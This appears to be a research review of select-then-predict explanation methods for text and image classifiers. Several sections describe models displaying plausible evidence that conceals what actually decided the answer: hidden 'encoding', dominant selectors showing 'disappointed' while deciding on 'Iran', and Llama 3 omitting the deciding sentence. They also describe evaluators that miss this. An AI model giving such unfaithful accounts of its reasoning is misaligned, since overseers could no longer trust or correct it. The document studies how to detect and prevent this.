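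Suppose the correct label for the hotel review is "negative" and a developer wants to fix the error. On the summary reading, the fault seems to lie in the selector, which missed the broken lift, and not in the predictor, since "clean" does suggest "positive". The developer might then train the selector to notice complaints. But if the selector follows the "employer" rule, it already picks out "broken" whenever "employer" is absent, so the training would target an ability it already has. On the evidence reading, the display shows only what the system presents in support of a wrong answer and doesn't locate the fault.

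A traveller seeking advice doesn't know the right answer, and may reasonably skip the rest of the review if they take the displayed text for a summary. If they take it for evidence, they should treat it as the case for one side and look for the other side before booking. The design alone doesn't support either policy. The traveller may also trust the label more because a clean room is a sensible basis for it. But that is a judgement about whether the text justifies the label, and it would be the same for the coin-tossing program. The traveller learns something about the system from it only if the system reached its answer through the meaning of the word "clean".

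### Why convincing evidence is a poor target

Jacovi and Goldberg firmly reject the idea of addressing these problems by requiring displayed evidence to look convincing, though such a requirement would rule out a selection made up of commas. Their argument starts from what explanations are for. People explain things to learn, to check someone's understanding, to teach, to assign blame or to persuade, and plausibility serves the last of these purposes. Users of an AI system want to know how it reached its answer, not to be persuaded that the answer is right, even when it is.

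The conflict is sharpest when the answer is wrong, because a convincing highlight hides a mistake that an odd-looking one might reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the convincing highlight to a lie and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. The comparison fits poorly with their own warning about reading intentions into models, since training a selector to match the passages that people mark can produce convincing evidence without any intent to deceive. The accusation of lying applies better to a designer who rewards convincing evidence without checking whether the system used it.

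*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without making an ethical argument. Plausibility metrics compare an explanation with what people already believe, and those beliefs do not depend on the model. An annotator would mark "clean" as grounds for "positive" whether the system used the word's meaning, its letters or the word "employer" instead, so a high score can't show which one the system used.

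Other papers give plausibility a larger role. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes it among the properties explanations should have. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), researchers consulted users and AI experts. The users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and asked for concrete examples from their own work in care. One expert warned that a false explanation may do more harm in critical medical uses.

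*ExSum* (2022) offers the most careful defence, arguing that if two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human expectations may be preferable because it is easier to understand. That is reasonable when "correct" is a demanding standard, but in select-then-predict systems the standard may not be demanding. A system that displays "clean" and one that displays "was" give the same assurance about excluded text, so they are equally correct if correctness requires only exclusion. Choosing "clean" because it reads better would then make the display more convincing without making it more informative about the system.

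The dispute has become more pressing with language models that generate explanations of their own outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that these models learn from text written by people, so their explanations are plausible by default. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) found that most studies still measured plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the output with human explanations. Some researchers know of the objection to plausibility but still use it for a limited purpose. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the worry that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception, but lets evaluators mark an explanation down when they find its evidence implausible.

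### Later work on what readers expect

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) applies the idea of misalignment to another kind of explanation, importance scores. Researchers often compute these scores by replacing words with a blank marker and measuring how the model's confidence changes. Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned when people expect one kind of information from it and get another. They argue that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from data. But if the marker never appeared in training, the model's response to it depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting values. They therefore trained models on texts with most words blanked out as well as on ordinary texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on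 average across six datasets. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue for their account of what people expect without measuring it.

The 2022 paper by Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues gives a fuller account of how readers might go wrong. It deals with explanations of why a behaviour occurred, not justifications of why it was correct. According to the paper, people understand behaviour through what the actor took the situation to be, what in the world led the actor to see it that way, and what would have happened in a contrasting case. Other causes can affect the outcome without affecting the actor's view. For example, a self-driving car might crash because debris on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50, and because it then hit a bump. The debris changed how the car's software represented the sign, while the bump changed only the outcome.

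Highlighted text supplies only some of these elements, so the reader has to guess the others. In one of the paper's examples, a system labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and highlights "Mexican". The reader learns that the word mattered but not what it represented in the system. If it represented a country's cuisine, the natural contrast is "Best Indian I've ever had!"; if it represented a kind of food, the contrast might be "Best fish I've ever had!" A reader who guesses wrong will misjudge how the system treats other reviews. The analysis is qualitative and concerns an imagined reader.

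Jacovi and colleagues also change the standard of success, counting an explanation as successful if further observations don't contradict the reader's picture of the system. Faithfulness helps meet this standard but isn't strictly necessary. Someone who believes that the hotel system answers "positive" because the room was clean will be surprised when changing "employer" to "sister" makes it answer "negative". Explanation then becomes a process of testing, in which the reader can revise the picture and try another change.

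*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar idea to measure how faithfully language models explain their own answers. It calls Jacovi and Goldberg's framework compelling but its operational details underspecified. It proposes that a faithful explanation makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. The test checks whether an observer who sees the model's original answer can better predict its answer to a slightly altered question when also given the explanation.

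Jacovi and Goldberg expected aligned explanations to help people predict a model, but they had already warned that predictive success in tests of this kind would not necessarily expose a selector that makes the decision itself. The hotel review supports this warning. An observer who sees "clean" will correctly predict that changing "lift" to "shower" leaves the answer at "positive". The observer will predict incorrectly only if the test includes the change from "employer" to "sister".

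*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the same choice into its formal definition of a faithful explanation, which is relative to a stated set of changes to the input. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those changes to within a set tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in this way. Readers' expectations play no part in the definition. If the set contains only changes to unselected words with the mask held fixed, a select-then-predict display perfectly predicts that they have no effect. If the set also contains changes after which the selector runs again, the display of "clean" is not faithful under the "employer" rule. A reader who takes "clean" for the reason assumes that the display is faithful for the larger set, probably without knowing that the designer tested only the smaller one.

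## How the choice of evidence can encode the answer

A selector could pass on one word whenever it classifies a review as positive and two words whenever it classifies it as negative, so that the predictor would only have to count them. For the hotel review "Booked by my employer. The room was clean, the lift was broken", such a selector might pass on "clean", and the user would see "clean" beside the label "positive". That would look like a sensible explanation, even though the predictor would also output "positive" if it received "filthy", and "negative" if it received "clean" and "room" together.

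This is encoding because the choice of items carries information about the answer beyond the items' own content. The exclusion guarantee still holds. Hiding the positions of the words wouldn't prevent this particular code, because the predictor can still count the words.

### A definition of encoding

Several papers had described examples of encoding before Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition. Let v be the positions that the selector chose, a the words it found there, x_v the words at those positions in any given text, and y the label. E_v is 1 if the selector chose exactly the positions v, and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for displays that have some chance of occurring,

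P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right side is the probability of the label given the words alone. The left side adds the fact that the selector chose them. Suppose 60 percent of all reviews with "clean" as their eighth word are positive, but 95 percent of the reviews from which the counting selector passes on "clean" alone are positive. The extra 35 points come from the selector's choice and not from the word. (The label can be the correct one in the data or the model's own answer, depending on which of the two the explanation is about.)

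A selector's choice therefore encodes the answer only if the displayed words leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose them and the choice adds information about the label. A selector that always shows the eighth word can't encode anything. The "employer" rule, which chooses between "clean" and "broken", encodes the system's answer even though its predictor reads the words in the ordinary way.

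If a selection does not encode, the two probabilities are equal. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get", meaning that the display contains everything informative about the label that shaped the selection. A reader who knows nothing about the selector can then predict the label from the displayed words as well as someone who knows how the selector works. Like the exclusion guarantee, this property doesn't cover how the predictor uses a word.

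The definition covers quite different cases. In one of the paper's examples, a medical system shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely, though neither feature is informative about the illness. In another, a film review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector uses "not great" to determine that the review is negative, then shows "terrible", which describes the day. A display also encodes the answer if it leaves out a feature that determined which other features mattered, as in the troponin example.

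### Why training can favour a code

Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Jethani and colleagues proved in their Lemma 1 that the code can be the optimal solution when the selector and predictor train together. The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as labels, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, the optimal system selects at most one feature for each input.

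The proof constructs a code in which the selector classifies the input itself and then picks a feature whose position stands for the class. With ten digits and 784 pixels, it could select the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. The predictor then uses the pixel's position but not its value. Designers penalize each selected feature to keep explanations readable, and this penalty favors the code. Selecting the twenty pixels that really distinguish a 3 from an 8 would incur twenty times the penalty without improving the prediction.

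Jethani and colleagues extended the result to labels that the input does not fully determine. Different combinations of selected features can then represent different probabilities, such as "70 percent positive", and there are more than enough possible masks to do this.

The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. To test whether training finds it, Jethani and colleagues ran L2X, a jointly trained method from 2018, on a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, letting it select only one pixel from each image. Its predictor was right 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that saw whole images. When a separately trained evaluator predicted digits from the same pixels, its accuracy was 11.4 percent, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

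### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

The evaluator came from a procedure called EVAL-X:

1. Take a training example and toss a fair coin for each of its features.
2. Blank out every feature whose coin lands tails.
3. Train a new model to give the correct label from what remains, and repeat with fresh tosses throughout the training data.
4. Give this model the selections of the system under test.
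5. Compare its accuracy with that of the system's own predictor.

The coin tosses are unrelated to the label, so during training the evaluator can't use the pattern of blanks to predict the label and has to learn from the visible values. An evaluator trained on the selector's own output would not work, because it could learn the code as easily as the original predictor did.

REAL-X builds the same idea into the system. In each round of training, the predictor learns only from features selected by coin toss from a batch of examples. The selector then makes its own selections from the same batch, and the predictor scores them without learning from them. The selector shifts towards selections that make the correct label more probable, with a penalty for each feature selected. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it has no opportunity to learn to infer the label from which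 features the selector chose.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X except that it is jointly trained. They also tested all four methods on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart.

| Method | Digits: accuracy of own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | X-rays: average rank from radiologists |
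|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods scored between 51.7 and 54.0 percent, which is close to guessing, although their own predictors were right at least 73 percent of the time.

For the ranking, two radiologists looked at 50 X-rays. For each one, they saw the four methods' selections in random order and judged which gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, with ties allowed. REAL-X came first almost every time, which shows that a specialist could work from the patches it displayed, mostly around the margins of the heart. But the ranking is mainly evidence that the selections are plausible, and the EVAL-X scores are better evidence about encoding.

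### Why a good EVAL-X score is not enough

These experiments date from 2021, and by 2024 both EVAL-X and REAL-X turned out to have a gap. Puli and colleagues explain it with three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. With 90 percent probability, the label copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. One way to explain the label is to show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, without ever showing c. This explanation encodes, because the choice between a and b reveals c.

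EVAL-X can score a display by the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label:

EVAL-X = average of log P(y | x_v = a)

Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average of I(E_v ; y | x_v = a)

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the selector made this choice, once the displayed values are known. It is zero exactly when the selection does not encode. The weight α sets how heavily encoding counts. With natural logarithms and α = 20, the value that Puli and colleagues used in their experiments, the formulas give these scores for the three coins:

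| What the display shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| whichever of a and b matters, without c | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its highest score to the complete display, and Puli and colleagues prove that its best possible score always goes to a selection that doesn't encode. But the complete display needs two coins, and if the designer allows only one, the encoding display scores highest. This is the usual situation, because designers nearly always limit the length of a selection.

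STRIPE-X ranks the encoding display last. Puli and colleagues prove that for any non-encoding selection and any encoding one, some value of α ranks the non-encoding selection higher. They also show that a non-encoding selection scores at least as high as guessing from the overall label frequencies, which scores −0.69 when there are two equally common labels. A score below this threshold is therefore a warning sign of encoding. In practice, another trained model has to estimate the penalty, and with a large α even a small error can push a non-encoding selection below the threshold.

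REAL-X failed this test when it could select only one of an image's four patches. Puli and colleagues built images with a colour on the left and two photographs on the right, one above the other, each of a cat or a dog. The colour determined which photograph supplied the label. REAL-X selected that photograph in every image. Its predictor had not learned a private code, but the selection still hid the colour that had determined which photograph to show.

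The same omission appeared in explanations from Llama 3, an older language model from Meta. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews that described a person's day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and told it to list every word it had relied on.

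The model selected only "hollow" from a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, and only "resplendent" when the review's ending swapped the adjectives. On more than 70 percent of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Because the reviews followed a single template and the experiment used one prompt, the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of how often language models do this with ordinary text. The experiment does show that asking a model to list everything it used does not reliably prevent this omission.

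### Signs of encoding in text classifiers

In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg called encoding in text a "Trojan explanation", meaning one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. They describe three forms. The mask may carry the label by itself, as when highlights near the start of a text mean "positive". The selected items may stand for labels arbitrarily, with commas for one class and full stops for another. Or the selector may signal a class by leaving out anything that would suggest the other classes. Unlike Puli and colleagues' definition, this one depends on the reader, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this makes Trojans hard to model explicitly.

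To look for the first form, they trained a classifier to predict a system's answers from its masks alone, without the text. They tried this on the original 2016 design by Lei and colleagues, a successor from 2019, and FRESH, which trains its parts separately. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent; a dash means training failed.

| Texts | Guessing | 2016 design | 2019 successor | FRESH |
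|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News stories, four topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical evidence, three answers | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup posts, twenty topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

A second classifier received only counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text. It predicted the systems' answers somewhat better than it did with the same counts from the full text. For film reviews with the 2016 design, its score was 57.8 percent with the selected text and 51.2 percent with the full text.

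Neither result proves that the predictors used these signals, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A mask can predict the answer even when the selector is not encoding it. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, highlights that simply mark the verdict will also cluster there. In FRESH, the predictor reads a separate snippet and cannot see where in the text the words stood, yet the masks still predicted its answers better than chance. The experiment shows only that a signal was available and that nothing in the design prevented a predictor from using it.

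Holvoet's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, gives some evidence that predictors infer the answer from the choice of evidence. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim, which requires knowing the claim. A model that read only the articles was right 56 percent of the time. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict systems with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best systems selected a tenth or a fifth of the text, including none of the claim, and were still right 78 to 80 percent of the time. A separate model trained on full texts scored 49 percent on the same selections.

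A predictor given a few words from the article did much better than the 56 percent achieved by a model given the entire article, so information about the claim must have reached the predictor through the choice of words. The penalty forced the systems to pass on information this way, but some did so without it. Among systems that differed only in their random starting values and the length of their selections, the share of the claim they selected ranged from 2 to 94 percent. Several that selected 2 to 4 percent of it were still right about three times in four.

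### How a full stop becomes evidence

Liu and colleagues studied how such patterns begin in a 2025 paper. In their most striking example, the system correctly answered "positive" for a review that praises a beer's appearance, but the only evidence it displayed was a full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Full stops occur in favourable and unfavourable reviews alike, so they carry no information about the beer. But suppose that early in training the selector happens to pick a full stop from favourable reviews slightly more often. Full stops are now correlated with the "positive" label among the selections that reach the predictor. The predictor learns this correlation, and its success rewards the selector for picking more full stops from favourable reviews. The correlation comes from how the selector sampled the reviews, not from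 the reviews themselves.

Liu and colleagues supported this account with an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. They removed accuracy from the selector's objective so that it picked roughly 10 percent of each text at random, then trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor fitted about 95 percent of the training examples. A predictor trained on full texts scored about 58 percent on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real information about aroma.

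The selector ignored the label, so it couldn't have encoded the answer. The 95 percent accuracy came from a predictor that memorized accidental patterns, which is why it didn't carry over to new reviews. The 58 percent may also understate what the fragments contained, since a model trained only on whole reviews may do poorly on fragments. EVAL-X avoids that problem by training on incomplete inputs. The experiment shows that a predictor readily learns meaningless patterns, but they become a code only when the selector responds to the predictor's success.

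Their remedy adds a third component, an attacker, which looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give each label equal probability when it sees the attacker's selections. This reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50 percent on the beer reviews. It also raised the overlap with words that people had marked by up to 9 points on a 100-point scale, although that overlap measures plausibility. Holvoet tried a simpler correction, a penalty for disagreeing with a separately trained model about the same selections. With a fifth of the text selected, the best system then scored 90 percent and the separate model scored 88 percent.

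### What Hide&Seek can guarantee

Hide&Seek, the 2026 system by Ellinson and colleagues, replaces the parts of the input that the selector leaves out with values drawn at random from other examples, rather than blanking them out. A predictor can use blanks as a signal, but random, ordinary values are harder to recognize as gaps, so it can infer less from which parts were left out.

One test used eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label. A system that replaces hidden numbers with blanks can exploit this by hiding the eleventh whenever it is negative, so that the blank itself means "negative". It then shows the eleventh number only half the time and loses no accuracy. INVASE showed it about 51 percent of the time, almost exactly what this strategy predicts, and L2X about 58 percent. Hide&Seek's median was 100 percent.

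REAL-X also scored 100 percent, and Ellinson and colleagues list it as free from leakage, their term for this kind of signalling. This is compatible with the cats and dogs result because REAL-X could select as many numbers as it needed here, with a penalty for selecting more, whereas Puli and colleagues had allowed it only one patch.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) set a stricter standard in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*. They proved that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it selects, so changing an unselected word must never make the selection more or less likely. On a small problem where they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded it, so all three must have leaked.

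Their own method, SUWR, meets the standard by uncovering features step by step. Each choice depends only on values already uncovered, and uncovered features stay uncovered. The drawback is that the system must make its first choice without seeing any values. For a hotel review, it would have to decide which position to uncover before reading a word.

Hide&Seek's selector reads everything, so it doesn't meet this standard. Ellinson and colleagues offer a guarantee on two conditions: the mask must consist of zeros and ones, and the replacement values must fit the selected ones as naturally as the originals did. The working system meets neither condition. It draws each replacement separately, and it uses weights between 0 and 1, counting a feature as selected if its weight exceeds 0.5. A feature with a weight of 0.4 therefore counts as unselected, but part of it still reaches the predictor,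 so the exclusion guarantee fails.

Even the two conditions are not quite enough, because the proof treats the mask as fixed in advance. In one counterexample, the label is the result of the second of two fair coin tosses. The selector keeps the first result if the two match and otherwise keeps nothing, and fresh tosses replace whatever it does not keep. The predictor receives two ordinary results, with no indication of which are real. The original first toss was unrelated to the label, but the first result the predictor receives agrees with the label 75 percent of the time, because it always agrees when the original tosses matched and agrees half the time when they didn't. The guarantee does not exclude this code, though training would probably not settle on it, since showing the second result is simpler and always right.

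Experimental results are good when the conditions are mild. When Ellinson and colleagues made the eleven numbers strongly correlated, Hide&Seek still showed the deciding one more than 99 percent of the time. On real credit-card data with artificial labels, it beat INVASE and REAL-X on the three tasks with a deciding feature, but 28 to 39 percent of the features it selected had not been used to determine the label.

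They did not test it on text, which would be a harder case. They note that a predictor could exploit separate random draws only if it learned which combinations of values are natural, and language models are very good at learning this. If random words from other reviews surrounded "clean", a language model could easily detect which words did not belong.

### What a reader would wrongly conclude

In these experiments, nobody asked readers what they thought the evidence meant. The conclusions below are ones a reader would naturally draw if they believed the displayed evidence was the reason for the answer.

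| Display | Wrong conclusion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "clean", from the counting selector | A dirty room would have changed the label. | The predictor counted one word. |
| One pixel of a handwritten digit | The shade of that pixel identifies the digit. | Its position stood for the digit. |
| One photograph of a dog | The colour on the left was irrelevant. | The colour determined which photograph to show. |
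| "hollow", from Llama 3 | The end of the review did not matter. | The end determined which adjective applied. |
| Words from an article, none from the claim | The system reached its verdict without the claim. | The selector read the claim and chose words accordingly. |
| A full stop in a beer review | The system had nothing to go on, or punctuation reflects a beer's looks. | Training had tied full stops to favourable reviews. |
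| Features that Hide&Seek weights above 0.5 | The other features contributed nothing. | Some of their values may have reached the predictor. |

The full stop and the lone pixel are the least dangerous of these because they look wrong, which prompts readers to question them. A careful person might have highlighted "clean" or "hollow", so a reader has no reason to look further.

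## How a selector can decide first and show other evidence

A word shown as evidence can be a sensible reason for an answer even if it didn't determine that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector dominant if it reaches an answer from one part of the text, then gives the predictor another part that will make it agree. They illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

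In the example, the selector wrongly chooses "negative" for this review because of the word "Iran". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the label positive. But the system displays "disappointed" as evidence, so a reader would conclude that it gave too much weight to that word.

The selector does this because it is trained both to classify reviews correctly and to imitate highlights made by people. In the example's data, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". But people avoid citing a country as grounds for a bad review, so the selector does best when it uses "Iran" to decide the answer and shows "disappointed" as the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as an incentive for the model to lie and pretend it made an innocent mistake, but the two training signals can produce this behavior without any intent.

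A developer who trusted the display might add training reviews that use "disappointed" mildly, and the system could keep marking down films about Iran.

### How this differs from a private code

Suppose 60 percent of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but the share rises to 90 percent among those that also mention Iran. If the selector shows the predictor "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, then 90 percent of the reviews in which the predictor sees that word are negative. The predictor learns to answer "negative" with 90 percent confidence when it sees "disappointed", so the word conveys the information that the selector got from "Iran".

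Under the definition Puli and colleagues use, this counts as encoding because the selector's choice raises the probability of "negative" from 60 to 90 percent. They call it prediction-based encoding. Unlike in the cases of the counting selector and the full stop, the predictor here can take "disappointed" to mean what any reader would. The word does support the answer, so comparing it with the label reveals nothing wrong.

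If the predictor reads words in the ordinary way, the selector can get the answer "negative" only from a review that contains something unfavourable. With a mixed review, it can get either answer. In the hotel review, the predictor answers "positive" if the selector passes on "clean" and "negative" if it passes on "broken", and both displays look reasonable.

### Building one on purpose

Zheng and colleagues describe how someone could build such a system:

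1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts.
2. Add a rule that looks up the classifier's answer and picks the three most positive words in the text if the answer is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from those three words.
4. Train a new selector to reproduce the picks directly from the text, a procedure called distillation, and discard the classifier and the rule.

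The finished system has one selector and one predictor, like any other. Before step 4, a full-text classifier visibly made the decision. Distillation removes the classifier as a separate component, but the new selector still has to determine whether the hotel review is positive in order to choose between "clean" and "broken" as the rule did.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector could learn the same behaviour on its own during ordinary training. They compare the selected words to the numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Those numbers also determine the answer, but researchers rarely treat them as an explanation because the part of the network that produces them is opaque. The selected words are slightly more useful than this comparison suggests, since an auditor can read them and see what the predictor did not receive.

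In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built something close to the system that Zheng and colleagues discussed but did not build. Their classifier read whole film reviews and labelled 92.5 percent of them correctly. A simple rule then displayed the words most typical of the label the classifier had chosen, based on how often each word occurred under each label in the training data. The rule had access only to the classifier's chosen label, so the displayed words could not reflect how the classifier had reached its answer.

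Hsia and colleagues then tested the displays with EVAL-X, the independent evaluator trained on randomly blanked texts. Its accuracy was 61.5 percent with one displayed word, 83.7 percent with ten and 92.4 percent with a hundred. They counted a drop of more than 10 percent as detection, so displays of ten words went undetected. EVAL-X measures how well the displayed words predict the correct label, and words typical of negative reviews predict "negative" well. The penalty in STRIPE-X should in principle detect these displays, because the choice of words reveals the classifier's answer.

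The attacker that Liu and colleagues use against meaningless signals such as full stops would not help much either, because they designed it to leave real evidence intact. They prove that if a favourable phrase occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor will still classify it as positive with at least 75 percent confidence. A dominant selector that shows real evidence would therefore still be able to use such phrases.

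### Leaving out what determines which evidence matters

A selector can also decide only part of the answer from evidence it doesn't show. Jethani and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that a penalty on length favours leaving out features that only determine which others matter. They assume that the correct answer follows a decision tree. Some features determine which branch applies, and at the end of each branch a different set of features determines how likely each label is.

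The sets have to differ because the predictor infers the branch from the set it receives. If the same heart scan were alarming for one group of patients and reassuring for another, the predictor could not infer the patient's group from receiving the scan.

In the troponin example, the blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. Suppose the laboratory mixes up two samples and a patient with heart damage gets a normal troponin result. The system selects the chest X-ray, finds it clear and reports a low risk. A doctor who sees a clear X-ray beside "low risk" has no reason to question the blood test, because nothing on the screen shows that the system used it. Unlike a code, the X-ray is relevant evidence that the predictor uses.

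Jethani and colleagues tested the lemma on three artificial tasks with eleven random numbers each. The sign of the eleventh number determined which two or four of the others set the probability of the label. The table shows how often, in percent, each method displayed the eleventh number.

| Method | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| INVASE | 41.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 |
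| L2X | 24.3 | 31.2 | 61.5 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 | 24.5 | 27.2 |

The lemma predicts a rate of zero for the three jointly trained methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training. L2X selects up to a fixed number of features and is not penalized for each one, so it can include the eleventh number when it has selections left over. On the third task, four of the other numbers mattered at a time and L2X could select five, which may explain its rate of 61.5 percent.

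Hiding the eleventh number barely reduced accuracy. On the three tasks, INVASE's own predictor was right 71.3, 71.4 and 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.1, 71.5 and 79.6 percent for REAL-X. EVAL-X was also poor at detecting the omission. On the first task, L2X left out the eleventh number in about three cases out of four, yet its accuracy was slightly higher under EVAL-X (68.4 percent) than with its own predictor (67.1 percent). REAL-X showed the eleventh number every time, but up to 10.7 percent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1 percent for INVASE.

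### FRESH starts from a model that has read everything

FRESH can still have this problem, even though its selector and predictor never train together and so can't develop a private code between them. Its first component is a classifier trained to give the answer from the whole text. Jain and colleagues score the words using this classifier's attention weights or its gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the numbers representing each word. FRESH therefore classifies the text, selects words and classifies again, the same order as in Zheng and colleagues' construction.

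The selection rules differ, though. Zheng and colleagues' rule looks up the answer and picks words to match it, while FRESH keeps the highest-scoring words, whichever answer they support. If the first classifier relied on "Iran", accurate scores would rank "Iran" highly and FRESH would display it. Inaccurate scores might put "disappointed" first. Jain and colleagues allow inaccurate scores because the exclusion guarantee doesn't depend on their accuracy. But a reader who wants to know what led to the answer needs accurate scores, because they are the only link between the display and the model that read the whole text.

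Jain and colleagues also tried training the selector partly on passages that people had marked. This slightly improved predictions on biomedical abstracts but not on their question-answering task. It also rewards the selector for showing what a person would have shown, which is one of the conditions in the Iran example.

FRESH's accuracy doesn't show whether its snippets contained nearly everything relevant or whether the choice of words passed on some of the first classifier's verdict. With 30 percent of the words, it scored 0.94 on film reviews, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read them in full. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports a slightly higher score for FRESH than for the full text on Yelp reviews, 97.1 against 96.9.

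### Replacing words that should not matter

Zheng and colleagues' tests with changed wording probe a selector without looking inside it. Their program hid one noun, verb or adjective in a sentence from a film review and used a language model, BERT, to generate 30 words that would fit. The program accepted a replacement only if a dictionary of synonyms also listed it, as with "story" and "narrative". Five graduate students checked 100 of the altered sentences. They judged that 91 had kept their sentiment, and that in all 91 the originally selected words still supported the label.

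One of the two systems tested gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, and the other keeps or drops each word. Both sort sentences into five grades, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| | Weighted selection | Keep or drop |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Selection changes that fell on the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

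In the weighted system, the changes were often five or more words away from the replacement, roughly twice as far as in the other system. They were also spread over many sentences, so a few odd sentences do not explain them. The more accurate system was less stable, but two systems are too few to establish a trade-off.

These results don't show that either selector is dominant. A selector built the way Zheng and colleagues describe could be very stable, picking the same sentiment words whenever its hidden answer stayed the same, and an honest selector could switch between two equally good phrases. Many of the changes may also be harmless. In the keep-or-drop system, nouns and verbs made up about half of the selected words but 73 percent of the changes, while the adjectives and adverbs that carry most of the sentiment changed less often.

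### Answering first and checking the evidence afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and gives an answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks some of the words as evidence for that answer.
3. The predictor runs again on those words alone, and the system accepts the selection only if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

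Under predict-select-verify, the answer exists before the selector starts, so the selector can no longer influence it. The design also avoids the usual loss of accuracy, because the answer comes from the full text. Using mostly published results, Jacovi and Goldberg found that select-then-predict systems made between 0 and 199 percent more errors than comparable classifiers that read the full text. For FRESH, the increase was 90 percent on sentences from film reviews and 20 percent on whole reviews.

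Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the displayed text supports the answer. They state that the selection need not include all the evidence the predictor considered.

| | Select-then-predict | Predict-select-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Text available to the component that answers | the selection | the whole text |
| Does the predictor give this answer from the selection alone? | yes, by design | yes, after a check |
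| How unselected text can affect the answer | through the selection | directly |

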